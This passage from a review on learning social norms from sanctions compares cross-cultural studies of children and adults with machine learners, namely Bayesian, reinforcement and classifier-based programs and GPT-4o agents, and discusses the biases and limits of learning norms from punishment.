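Children who were watching intervened about three and a half times as often when the other child seemed to be breaking the rule. The difference appeared in every society, although it was least certain in Leipzig. It was largest among the Hai||om children of Namibia, where the researchers had expected it to be smallest. The Hai||om lived as hunter-gatherers until recently and tend to tolerate disobedience in children.

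The style of correction varied more. In all five rural communities, children clearly preferred orders such as "don't do it" to statements of the rule such as "you should put red on red". In the three cities, they used both about equally. Children also made many corrections without words, by pointing, shaking their heads or moving the blocks themselves.

A third child looking on would learn different things from these corrections. She would learn the rule from hearing "You should put red on red". If she heard only "No!" after a red square was placed on a blue one, she would know the move was wrong, but not whether the rule was about colour or something else. Moving the block shows her where it should have gone, and after several moves only one rule may fit. So a child who grows up with fewer explanations may be just as well informed, but she may need to see more corrections.

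The corrections seldom changed the other child's behaviour. Only 20 of the 188 children who sorted the blocks switched to the observer's rule. Those who switched had received an average of 22.3 corrections, compared with 8.8 for those who did not. The sorters had learned a different rule from an adult on video, and children who had not been taught a rule might have switched much sooner.

Children told an adult too rarely for Kanngiesser and colleagues to analyse, perhaps because they could easily deal with the matter themselves. Complaining about a misplaced block is also much safer than complaining about a stranger's litter. The experiment shows that children in all the societies studied are willing to correct one another when it takes little effort or risk, but it doesn't show how often they do so in daily life.

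### Where silence is good manners

People also have norms about enforcement, and in many places these favour leaving the offender alone. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people to rate possible responses to acts such as listening to music through headphones at a funeral, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate).

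| Response | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 |
| An angry remark to the offender | 2.61 |
| Talking to someone else about the offender | 2.40 |
| Avoiding the offender in future | 2.02 |

Participants in 31 countries gave the highest rating to doing nothing, and those in the other 26 gave it to an angry remark. The worse the act was, the less appropriate participants thought it was to do nothing. But for the minor breaches of custom that a newcomer most needs to learn about, people in more than half of these countries would consider silence the best response, so a visitor who wears headphones at a funeral there may believe that nobody minded.

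People in higher-income countries tended to rate gossip as more appropriate and physical confrontation as less appropriate. Where people disapprove of open confrontation, a learner may therefore depend more on hearing about violations than on seeing someone react to them. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) also found that people in China exerted more social control over uncivil behaviour than people in the United Kingdom.

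These are opinions about imaginary cases, from convenience samples that included many students. They have some connection with behaviour, since people in countries that rated a response as more appropriate also said they used it more (correlations of 0.40 to 0.60). But both answers came from the same questionnaire, and people may say they behave as they think they should. The Leipzig children provide a small independent check. They corrected others least, and Eriksson and colleagues found that German adults approved less of confrontation than Indian or Argentinian adults did.

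### Criticism around the camp

Criticism can be a regular part of conversation among people who live close together. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) analysed notes on 308 conversations in small communities in Botswana and Namibia, recorded in 1974 and in 1996–97. The Ju/'hoansi lived mainly by hunting and gathering in the first period, and more from government rations, pensions and wages in the second. Criticism of someone's conduct came up in 56% of the conversations, and praise in only 7%.

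Much of this criticism was public. The offender was present or within earshot in 69% of the 171 cases and absent in only 10%. In the rest, close relatives were there and would pass it on. On some evenings, one person's loud complaint could be heard at every hearth in the camp. Children were always present when three or more people criticised someone together, so they often had the chance to learn what adults objected to.

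The criticism people heard often came late and covered more than one act. Complaints about relatives were usually about general neglect, with particular incidents given as examples. When a man acted like a "big shot", people generally began with jokes or mimicry, then criticized him harshly over the following days if he took no notice. One such man left for a few weeks after others refused to share meat with him. Another slaughtered one of his few cows and shared the meat widely. A child who saw only the slaughter would have been unlikely to connect it with boasting.

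Talk also made some things clearer than a simple punishment would have. The Ju/'hoansi themselves attributed about 6% of the criticisms to pure jealousy of other people's possessions, and in these cases others eventually told the complainer to be quiet. Listeners who heard the whole conversation could learn that the accused had done nothing wrong and that such accusations were unacceptable, while someone who heard only the first half would learn the opposite.

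Some failings attracted little criticism. Wiessner reports that people did not bother to criticize those who were regularly lazy or stingy, but these people had lower standing, fewer marriage opportunities and fewer exchange partners. Women made all eight recorded complaints about failures to share meat. The men kept quiet, but said in private that they would punish the offender by sharing nothing from their own next kill.

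Even when a group criticised someone, everybody present joined in only 34% of the time. Some kept quiet because they disagreed, but others did so out of loyalty to a relative they knew was in the wrong, or to leave the target enough support to stay in the camp. The most respected person in a camp stayed out of 28 of the 45 group criticisms he or she was present for. Observers here could therefore learn very little from a leader's silence about whether an offence mattered, though elsewhere they might reasonably take it as a sign that it didn't.

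Wiessner chose times when more than three people were talking, so her figures don't represent all conversation. One offence could also lead to several of the cases she counted. Her method missed people who quietly stopped helping someone, so the true amount of enforcement could have been higher and the share of it that was spoken lower.

### What a learner gains from gossip

Gossip can make up for some of what bystanders miss. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes it as a way to establish approval or disapproval of behaviour and to damage the offender's reputation. If an old woman frowns at a man in a temple, a traveller watching has to guess what he did wrong. If she later tells a friend that he "stood on the sill, as if nobody had taught him", anyone listening learns which act it was and that he should have known better. The friend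 may then agree or object, which gives the listener a second opinion on the rule.

Someone who listens to gossip hears one side of the story, often from a person who dislikes the one being discussed. The listener may also learn only that someone is rude or selfish, and not what they did. People gossip with those they know, so a traveller who doesn't speak the language will see the occasional shout but miss the conversations, which probably contain most of the explanations.

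### How much silence can show

*A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* found that people in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States thought it least likely that someone had broken a norm when the group looked neutral. Their average likelihood rating was 2.24, compared with 3.82 when the group looked angry and 3.17 when it looked sad. They were right to treat neutral faces as evidence that no norm had been broken, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people react when someone does break one.

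Suppose bystanders object to 20% of wrong acts, roughly as in Cologne, and to 2% of harmless ones (an invented figure). An observer who thinks an act is equally likely to be wrong or harmless should raise her estimate that it is wrong from 50% to 91% if someone objects, but lower it only to 45% if no one does. A single silence had a much larger effect in the earlier illustration, where a just enforcer punished nine wrong acts in ten.

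Repeated silence is more informative. If ten bystanders each see the act and say nothing, the same calculation lowers her estimate to 12%. This assumes that they all noticed the act and decided independently whether to speak. If they all kept quiet because the offender was frightening, or because people there consider it rude to correct a stranger, she may learn little more from ten silences than from one.

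## How machine learners that use sanctions compare with people

A sanction-based learner is a computer program that works out a group's norms from records of what people did and when others objected. For example, it might get a record of what visitors to a temple did and when somebody shouted, and have to work out what people there forbid. Giving the program a list of rules would be simpler, but Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* that some rules are unwritten, that rules change, and that other participants may be malicious.

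Researchers have mostly tested these learners in simulated worlds where the other agents are programs too. Some work, such as *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), is also about people.

### Searching for what came before a sanction

Some of the first machine learners to use sanctions, from around 2010, used data mining. Such a program might observe a restaurant where customers arrive, order, eat, pay, tip and leave. It can recognise a waiter's shout as a sanction but has no information about the reason for it. Whenever a waiter shouts, the program stores the events that led up to the shout, then searches the stored sequences for recurring events.

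This is enough to find a prohibition, such as a rule against smoking at the table. An obligation is harder to find, because the waiter is shouting about something the customer didn't do. The program has to compare the sequences that ended in a shout with those that didn't, and find that tipping is missing from the first group. It outputs a list of suspected norms, and can drop a norm when it finds no more evidence of sanctions.

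Cranefield and colleagues note that this approach needs many sanctions, but about four in five passengers on the station platforms in Cologne did not object to litter. Dropping a norm when sanctions stop is also risky, because they stop both when people abandon a rule and when everybody obeys it.

### Weighing candidate norms

Cranefield and colleagues' own program learns from obedience as well as from sanctions. It watches others move around a network of points, which could stand for the rooms of a temple. It starts with every norm it can express, such as "never enter room B" or "after room A, go to room C next". For each candidate it keeps the odds that the norm holds, compared with there being no norms at all, and updates them after each visitor:

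```
new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms)
```

It does this once for the sanctions along the visitor's route and once for the route itself.

For the sanctions, the designer sets the probability that somebody notices a violation, the probability that a person who notices it will sanction it, and a small probability that somebody punishes for private reasons such as malice. The program uses these to calculate how much weight to give silence. With the figures from the earlier example about bystanders, one shout multiplies the odds by 10 and one silence multiplies them by about 0.82.

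To learn from visitors' routes, the program needs information about the plans they might have. If the shortest way to the altar crosses a courtyard and every visitor walks around it, the detours are evidence of a ban even if nobody ever shouts.

Some norms remain impossible to tell apart, however many visitors the learner watches. If the only ways from the gate to the altar are through room B or room C, a ban on B and a duty to use C predict the same behaviour and sanctions. People can often avoid this problem because someone explains the rule.

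In simulations, the program learned norms from fewer observations than earlier programs needed. But it handles only one norm at a time, and real places usually have several.

### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learner tries actions and gradually does more of whatever has brought it reward. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put a group of these learners in a simulated field with 24 kinds of berry. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took 100 time steps to act, which made it hard to trace to the berry. Once the poison acted, each berry the learner ate was worth 1 point instead of 4.

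In some versions of the game, the poisonous berry was taboo. Any player who ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. A player who then zapped the offender took 35 points from it but lost 20 for using the zap, for a net gain of 15.

The taboo helped because the penalty for eating the berry could come long before the poison took effect. More surprisingly, players learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably when a harmless berry was also taboo. Köster and colleagues think the second taboo gave them more practice. However, the players never had to discover what was forbidden, since the game marked offenders. They could comply just by learning that other players zap those who eat certain berries, which is the simplest of the five conclusions from the temple.

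In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the players determine what counts as an offence. In one game, they plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Everyone gains if they agree on a colour, but half prefer red and half prefer green. Each player takes on the colour it last planted, so the others can see its choice.

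1. A public record lists each occasion when one player could have zapped another, what the first player saw, and whether it fired.
2. Each player has a classifier, a program that predicts from an image whether the group would punish what is going on. The classifier trains on the public record.
3. A player gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval. It pays a penalty twice as large for zapping when the classifier doesn't.
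4. Being zapped is costly, so players learn to avoid whatever the others punish.

A small chance difference in who gets zapped can therefore grow into a norm. If players happen to zap green planters slightly more often at first, the classifiers learn the pattern and the bonuses strengthen it. Groups with classifiers were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more on average, though some settled on blue, which no player preferred.

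### Learning from restraint

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a learner that needs no sanctions. It assumes that everyone follows the same norms while otherwise pursuing their own interests. If a hungry player walks past apples on somebody else's land, a norm against taking them would explain why the player left them.

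In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced players who followed five norms and had to identify those norms among 68 candidates. It learned most of the five within 300 time steps. Oldenburg and Tan compare this with the millions of steps that trial-and-error methods need.

In another experiment, players died and newcomers replaced them. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when each player lived for only 50 steps, but the duties disappeared even when players lived for 600 steps. Each duty applied to one role, such as cleaner, so a newcomer had only one or two players to learn it from. Sanctions might have helped, because a reprimand for a missed duty shows a newcomer that the duty exists.

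| Learner | Input | Inference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event mining | Sequences of events, including sanctions | Finds events that recur, or are missing, before sanctions | List of suspected norms |
| Cranefield and colleagues | Routes, with any sanctions along the way | Updates the odds of each candidate norm | Odds for every candidate |
| Köster and colleagues | Images of the game, and points | Trial and error | Habits of avoiding berries and zapping offenders |
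| Vinitsky and colleagues | The same, plus a public record of zaps | Trains a classifier, then trial and error | Predictions of what the group punishes, and matching habits |
| Oldenburg and Tan | Everyone's actions, with no sanctions | Updates the probability of each candidate norm | Norms to follow |

### Language-model agents and human punishers

A language model has already learned a lot about human norms from text. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tested whether agents built on GPT-4o, now an old model, behave like the people in two published experiments. Each agent received a written description of the game and what had happened so far, answered a series of prompts about the situation, and then gave a decision.

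In the first experiment, an agent watched one player refuse to share $10 with another and could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. A second agent then decided how much money to entrust to the first. In the human version, people trusted punishers more than non-punishers, and punishers returned a larger share of the money.

Every GPT-4o agent punished at first. When Cross and colleagues gave each agent a persona with its own background and personality, the mix of punishers and non-punishers became more like that among people. The agents still trusted punishers and non-punishers about equally until the researchers also prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was.

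| | People | GPT-4o agents with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent to punishers | 62% | 50% |
| Share of money sent to non-punishers | 45% | 41% |
| Share returned by punishers | 45% | 55% |
| Share returned by non-punishers | 37% | 45% |
| Standard deviation of the share sent (percentage points) | 37–38 | 13–16 |

Both differences between punishers and non-punishers are in the same direction as in people. But the agents varied much less than people in how much they sent, so a simulation based on them would miss many very trusting and very suspicious people.

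The second experiment was about gossip and exclusion in a game where players could contribute to a common fund. The same agents reproduced three of the six human effects, and five of the six when given a further prompt about their long-term earnings.

Cross and colleagues counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in people, which is a fairly lenient standard. They also added components to the agents until the results matched. The human experiments date from 2014 and 2016, so GPT-4o's training data may include descriptions of them. A better test would be to check their new prediction that people punish less in private. The agents' punishment rate fell from 65% when others would know about it to 49% when nobody would.

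These experiments don't show that the agents can learn a norm from a sanction, because the offence was selfishness, which a language model presumably already associates with disapproval. To test learning, researchers could give a language model the stories about "daxing", with new nonsense words in case the model has seen the originals.

*Punish and Voice* also compares simulated players with people in a laboratory game where players could punish, send messages or do both. The simulated players become more or less inclined to follow a norm depending on what they see others do. Similar results in the simulation and the laboratory would show that this mechanism could explain people's behaviour, though a different one might produce the same totals.

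### A test of what people infer

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested a model of norm inference on 200 American adults. In one of the two stories, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has been watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. The other story is about littering.

Some participants estimated the probabilities needed for the inference, such as how likely Casey would be to speak up if there was a norm and Casey wanted the tray returned. Tan and Ong used these estimates and Bayes' rule to predict what other participants would conclude after learning what Bailey and Casey did.

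People became less sure that a norm existed when Bailey left the tray, and more sure again if Casey objected. In the main model, norms affect both what people want and what they do. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.94 for the tray and 0.93 for the litter.

The results are weaker evidence about how people think of norms. Two rival models did better than the main one in the tray story, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, and even a model with desires but no norms reached 0.94. The main model did best only in the litter story. Many participants were also certain from the start that the norms existed, which left little for them to learn. Tan and Ong recommend testing people in a less familiar setting, as the experiments on invented acts such as blicking and daxing do.

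### Eight points of comparison

The table compares four of the learners with people on eight abilities. It leaves out Köster and colleagues' players, which didn't have to work out what was forbidden, and the GPT-4o agents, which had no unknown norm to learn.

| Ability | Event mining | Cranefield and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues | Oldenburg and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from few examples | Needs many sanctions | Relatively few observations | Millions of steps | Hundreds of steps |
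| Learn with no sanctions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apply a norm to new acts | No | No | Not tested | Only if its rules cover them |
| Tell a norm from one person's dislike | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Weigh the enforcer's motives | No | No | No | No enforcers to weigh |
| Resist sanctions that contradict beliefs about harm | No | Could be extended | Could be extended | No sanctions to resist |
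| Separate custom from morality | No | No | No | No |
| Go on to enforce the norm | No | No | Yes | Could be extended |

#### Few examples, or none

Three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something only once protested when someone else did it differently, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers trained for 50 million steps. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the children had already been watching people for three years, while the classifiers had to learn even to recognise a berry. Oldenburg and Tan's learner was much faster than the classifiers, partly because it started with a complete list of candidate norms and a good model of how its world worked. A fairer test would be to train a program in many simulated societies and then count how many examples it needs to learn the norms of a new one.

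Fast learning also led to mistakes. By the end of the main experiment's 300 steps, Oldenburg and Tan's learner had found 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. In a version with just one real norm, only 6% of the accepted norms were real. Some of the false norms were variants of real ones, such as a different threshold for how dirty the river could get. Others came from coincidences. For example, the learner never saw anyone move when more than 55% of the river was dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty, and it concluded that players must not move then.

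Three-year-olds also infer norms from little evidence, but they seldom protested when the adult's original action looked like an accident. They apparently use a person's intentions to decide what to treat as a norm. The learner did not consider intentions, and it also made the opposite mistake of doubting a real norm. This norm required a farmer to pay a cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. The learner treated these failures as evidence against the norm, and its final confidence in it averaged only 0.4.

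People may also remember rules that nobody breaks any more, which is difficult for some programs. When Vinitsky and colleagues let their classifiers keep training, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suspect that the classifiers may have forgotten how to classify an offence once it had disappeared. They solved this by stopping the training early, but the classifiers then couldn't learn new norms.

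The players also did worse when they could learn only from sanctions they had seen themselves, though still better than players with no classifier. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the public record to gossip. Most people have no complete record of sanctions, so the version with limited information is closer to daily life.

#### New acts and new groups

In Hardecker and Tomasello's study, two-year-olds objected only to the act the adult had objected to, while three-year-olds also objected to a new wrong action. Event mining and the program by Cranefield and colleagues are more like the two-year-olds, since they don't apply a norm about room B to room D. Oldenburg and Tan's learner uses more general rules, such as a ban on entering other people's land where apples grow, which covers every such patch. However, it can't learn a rule that its designers left out of its list of possible rules.

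Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier makes a prediction for any image, so it would make one about a new act. Researchers could test whether that prediction is sensible by adding a fourth colour of berry after training. A player that had learned "plant what the group plants" should zap anyone who plants the new colour, while one that had learned "zap green" should not.

Three-year-olds also limited the rules of a game to their own group, and let a foreigner named Henri play his own way. The machine learners mostly assume a single society. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could use records of sanctions to adapt to the driving customs of different cities. To do this, the car would need to work out where one set of customs ends and another begins.

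#### Private dislike and the enforcer's motives

Radkani and colleagues' participants learned a little over half as much about an act when the authority didn't particularly care about justice as when it did. Cranefield and colleagues' program can't make this adjustment, because it uses the same probability of private punishment for everybody and records that somebody objected but not who. One bad-tempered person who keeps shouting about the same thing could therefore lead it to infer a norm, though a single stray shout won't.

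Vinitsky and colleagues' public record shows who zapped whom, but the classifiers don't use this information. Players also zap rivals to reach a berry first, and these selfish zaps go into the training data with the rest. The classifiers may have learned early on that players zap anyone who might compete with them for a berry.

Tan and Ong's model comes closer to what people do. It includes Casey's own wishes, so Casey's request can count as evidence that a norm exists, that Casey likes tidy tables, or both.

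The enforcer can matter a great deal. Suppose a program assumes that a sanction follows 90% of violations and 10% of other acts. It starts with a probability of 0.50 that the temple forbids stepping on the sill. The old woman's first shout raises this to 0.90, and her second raises it to 0.99.

Now take an observer who thinks the old woman is only 20% likely to be just. As in the earlier illustration, a just enforcer punishes with the probabilities above, while an indifferent one punishes half of all acts, wrong or harmless. After two shouts the calculation is:

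```
P(two shouts | wrong)    = 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.362
P(two shouts | harmless) = 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.202
P(wrong | two shouts)    = 0.362 / (0.362 + 0.202) = 0.64
```

The last column of the table is for an observer with a worse suspicion, that the woman shouts at 90% of what visitors do. This observer also thinks there is a 20% chance that she is just.

| Shouts | Program that ignores the enforcer | Observer who suspects indifference | Observer who suspects she shouts at nearly everything |
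|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

Enough shouts convince the first observer, because an indifferent woman would have ignored some of the visitors who stepped on the sill. No number of shouts convinces the second observer, who would need to see the woman leave other acts alone. A learner that records only what came before a sanction would therefore discard the most useful evidence.

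Cranefield and colleagues' program could do better if it recorded who shouted and estimated a separate rate of private punishment for each person. Radkani and colleagues' model already evaluates the act and the enforcer together, but someone has to specify which act the enforcer is punishing. A learner that combined the two could infer the norm and estimate how far to trust the person enforcing it. It would need more computing because it would have to update its estimates of norms and enforcers together.

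#### Harm and custom

In Kenward and Östh's study, most four-year-olds did not follow an adult doll that punished the victim of an attack. A designer could try to give Cranefield and colleagues' program similar resistance by setting low starting odds for norms that conflict with avoiding harm.

A low starting probability would only delay the mistake. If a program starts with a 1% probability that comforting a crying child is banned, and is then shown three people being punished for it, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from the last example would raise that 1% to 88%. An observer who started with the same 1% belief, but was also 80% sure that the enforcer was just, would reach only 19%, because the observer could blame the enforcer for the punishments. The observer's belief that the enforcer was just would fall from 80% to 21%.

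None of the learners distinguishes custom from morality. In Köster and colleagues' game, the poisonous berry and the harmless one brought the same penalty, so a player that hadn't worked out the effects of the poison couldn't tell the important taboo from the silly one. Oldenburg and Tan's learner can treat some norms as more serious than others, but a serious norm may still be a custom rather than a moral rule.

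The studies of children suggest what a program would need to observe. It could record whether somebody cried before the sanction, as victims did in Smetana's day-care observations. It could check whether other groups punish the same act, and whether the sanctions stop when someone in charge permits the act. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using language models to supply starting beliefs about norms, and these could include beliefs about which acts hurt people. This would help more with familiar acts than with invented ones.

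#### Enforcing the norm

Event mining produces a list of norms without specifying what a program should do with them. Oldenburg and Tan's players obey the norms they learn but don't correct one another, although the researchers explain how to add sanctions to the game.

Vinitsky and colleagues' players enforce norms because their designers reward them for punishing what the group punishes. If children punished in this way, psychologists might take it as evidence of a commitment to the group's rules. Heyes would object that people's enforcement can be just as simple and can depend on their mood. She cites research in which people who had watched videos that made them angry punished more and donated less than people who had watched videos that made them happy, although the videos were unrelated to the decision.

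Researchers could help test her account by building a program designed to prefer familiar actions and avoid surprises, and which has learned that saying "No!" makes others stop. They could then give it the experiences the three-year-olds had. If it protested about twice as often after a confident demonstration as after an improvised one, without any representation of what anyone ought to do, her account would look much stronger.

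Groups also have rules about how to punish, which researchers call metanorms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish certain violations learn general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations. Vinitsky and colleagues' players learn when to zap, but they couldn't learn that people in a group prefer private correction to public confrontation, because zapping is their only way to object.

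### Where people are a poor standard

Some of what people learn from sanctions is wrong or harmful. Children in Salali and colleagues' game copied a model who punished equal sharing. Adults who read that aliens punish blicking concluded that it is harmful, so they might conclude the same about a harmless act that a cruel government punishes. A program that learned from sanctions exactly as people do would make these mistakes too.

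People can also maintain norms that do them no good. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the groups that settled on blue berries with real societies, where norms sometimes preserve inefficient economic arrangements or discriminate against classes of people. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* adds the problem of outdated norms. Designers can train a robot on texts that illustrate a society's norms, such as children's stories, but stories from 10 or 20 years ago may contain ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned.

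Records of sanctions are also biased. In the Dutch diaries, powerful people confronted offenders more often than others did, so a learner that relied on confrontations would pick up powerful people's dislikes more readily than other people's.

How much this matters depends on what the program is for. A program that predicts how the public will react to a punishment should reproduce people's mistakes. One that acts among people needs to be able to recognise that a group punishes equal sharing without joining in the punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues' players can't easily do that, because the classifier's prediction of what the group will punish also determines which zaps earn a bonus. Oldenburg and Tan's learner first estimates which norms people follow, and a separate setting determines the learner's penalty for breaking each one. A designer could set that penalty to zero for a norm the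 learner should know about but not obey, though someone would still have to decide which norms those are.
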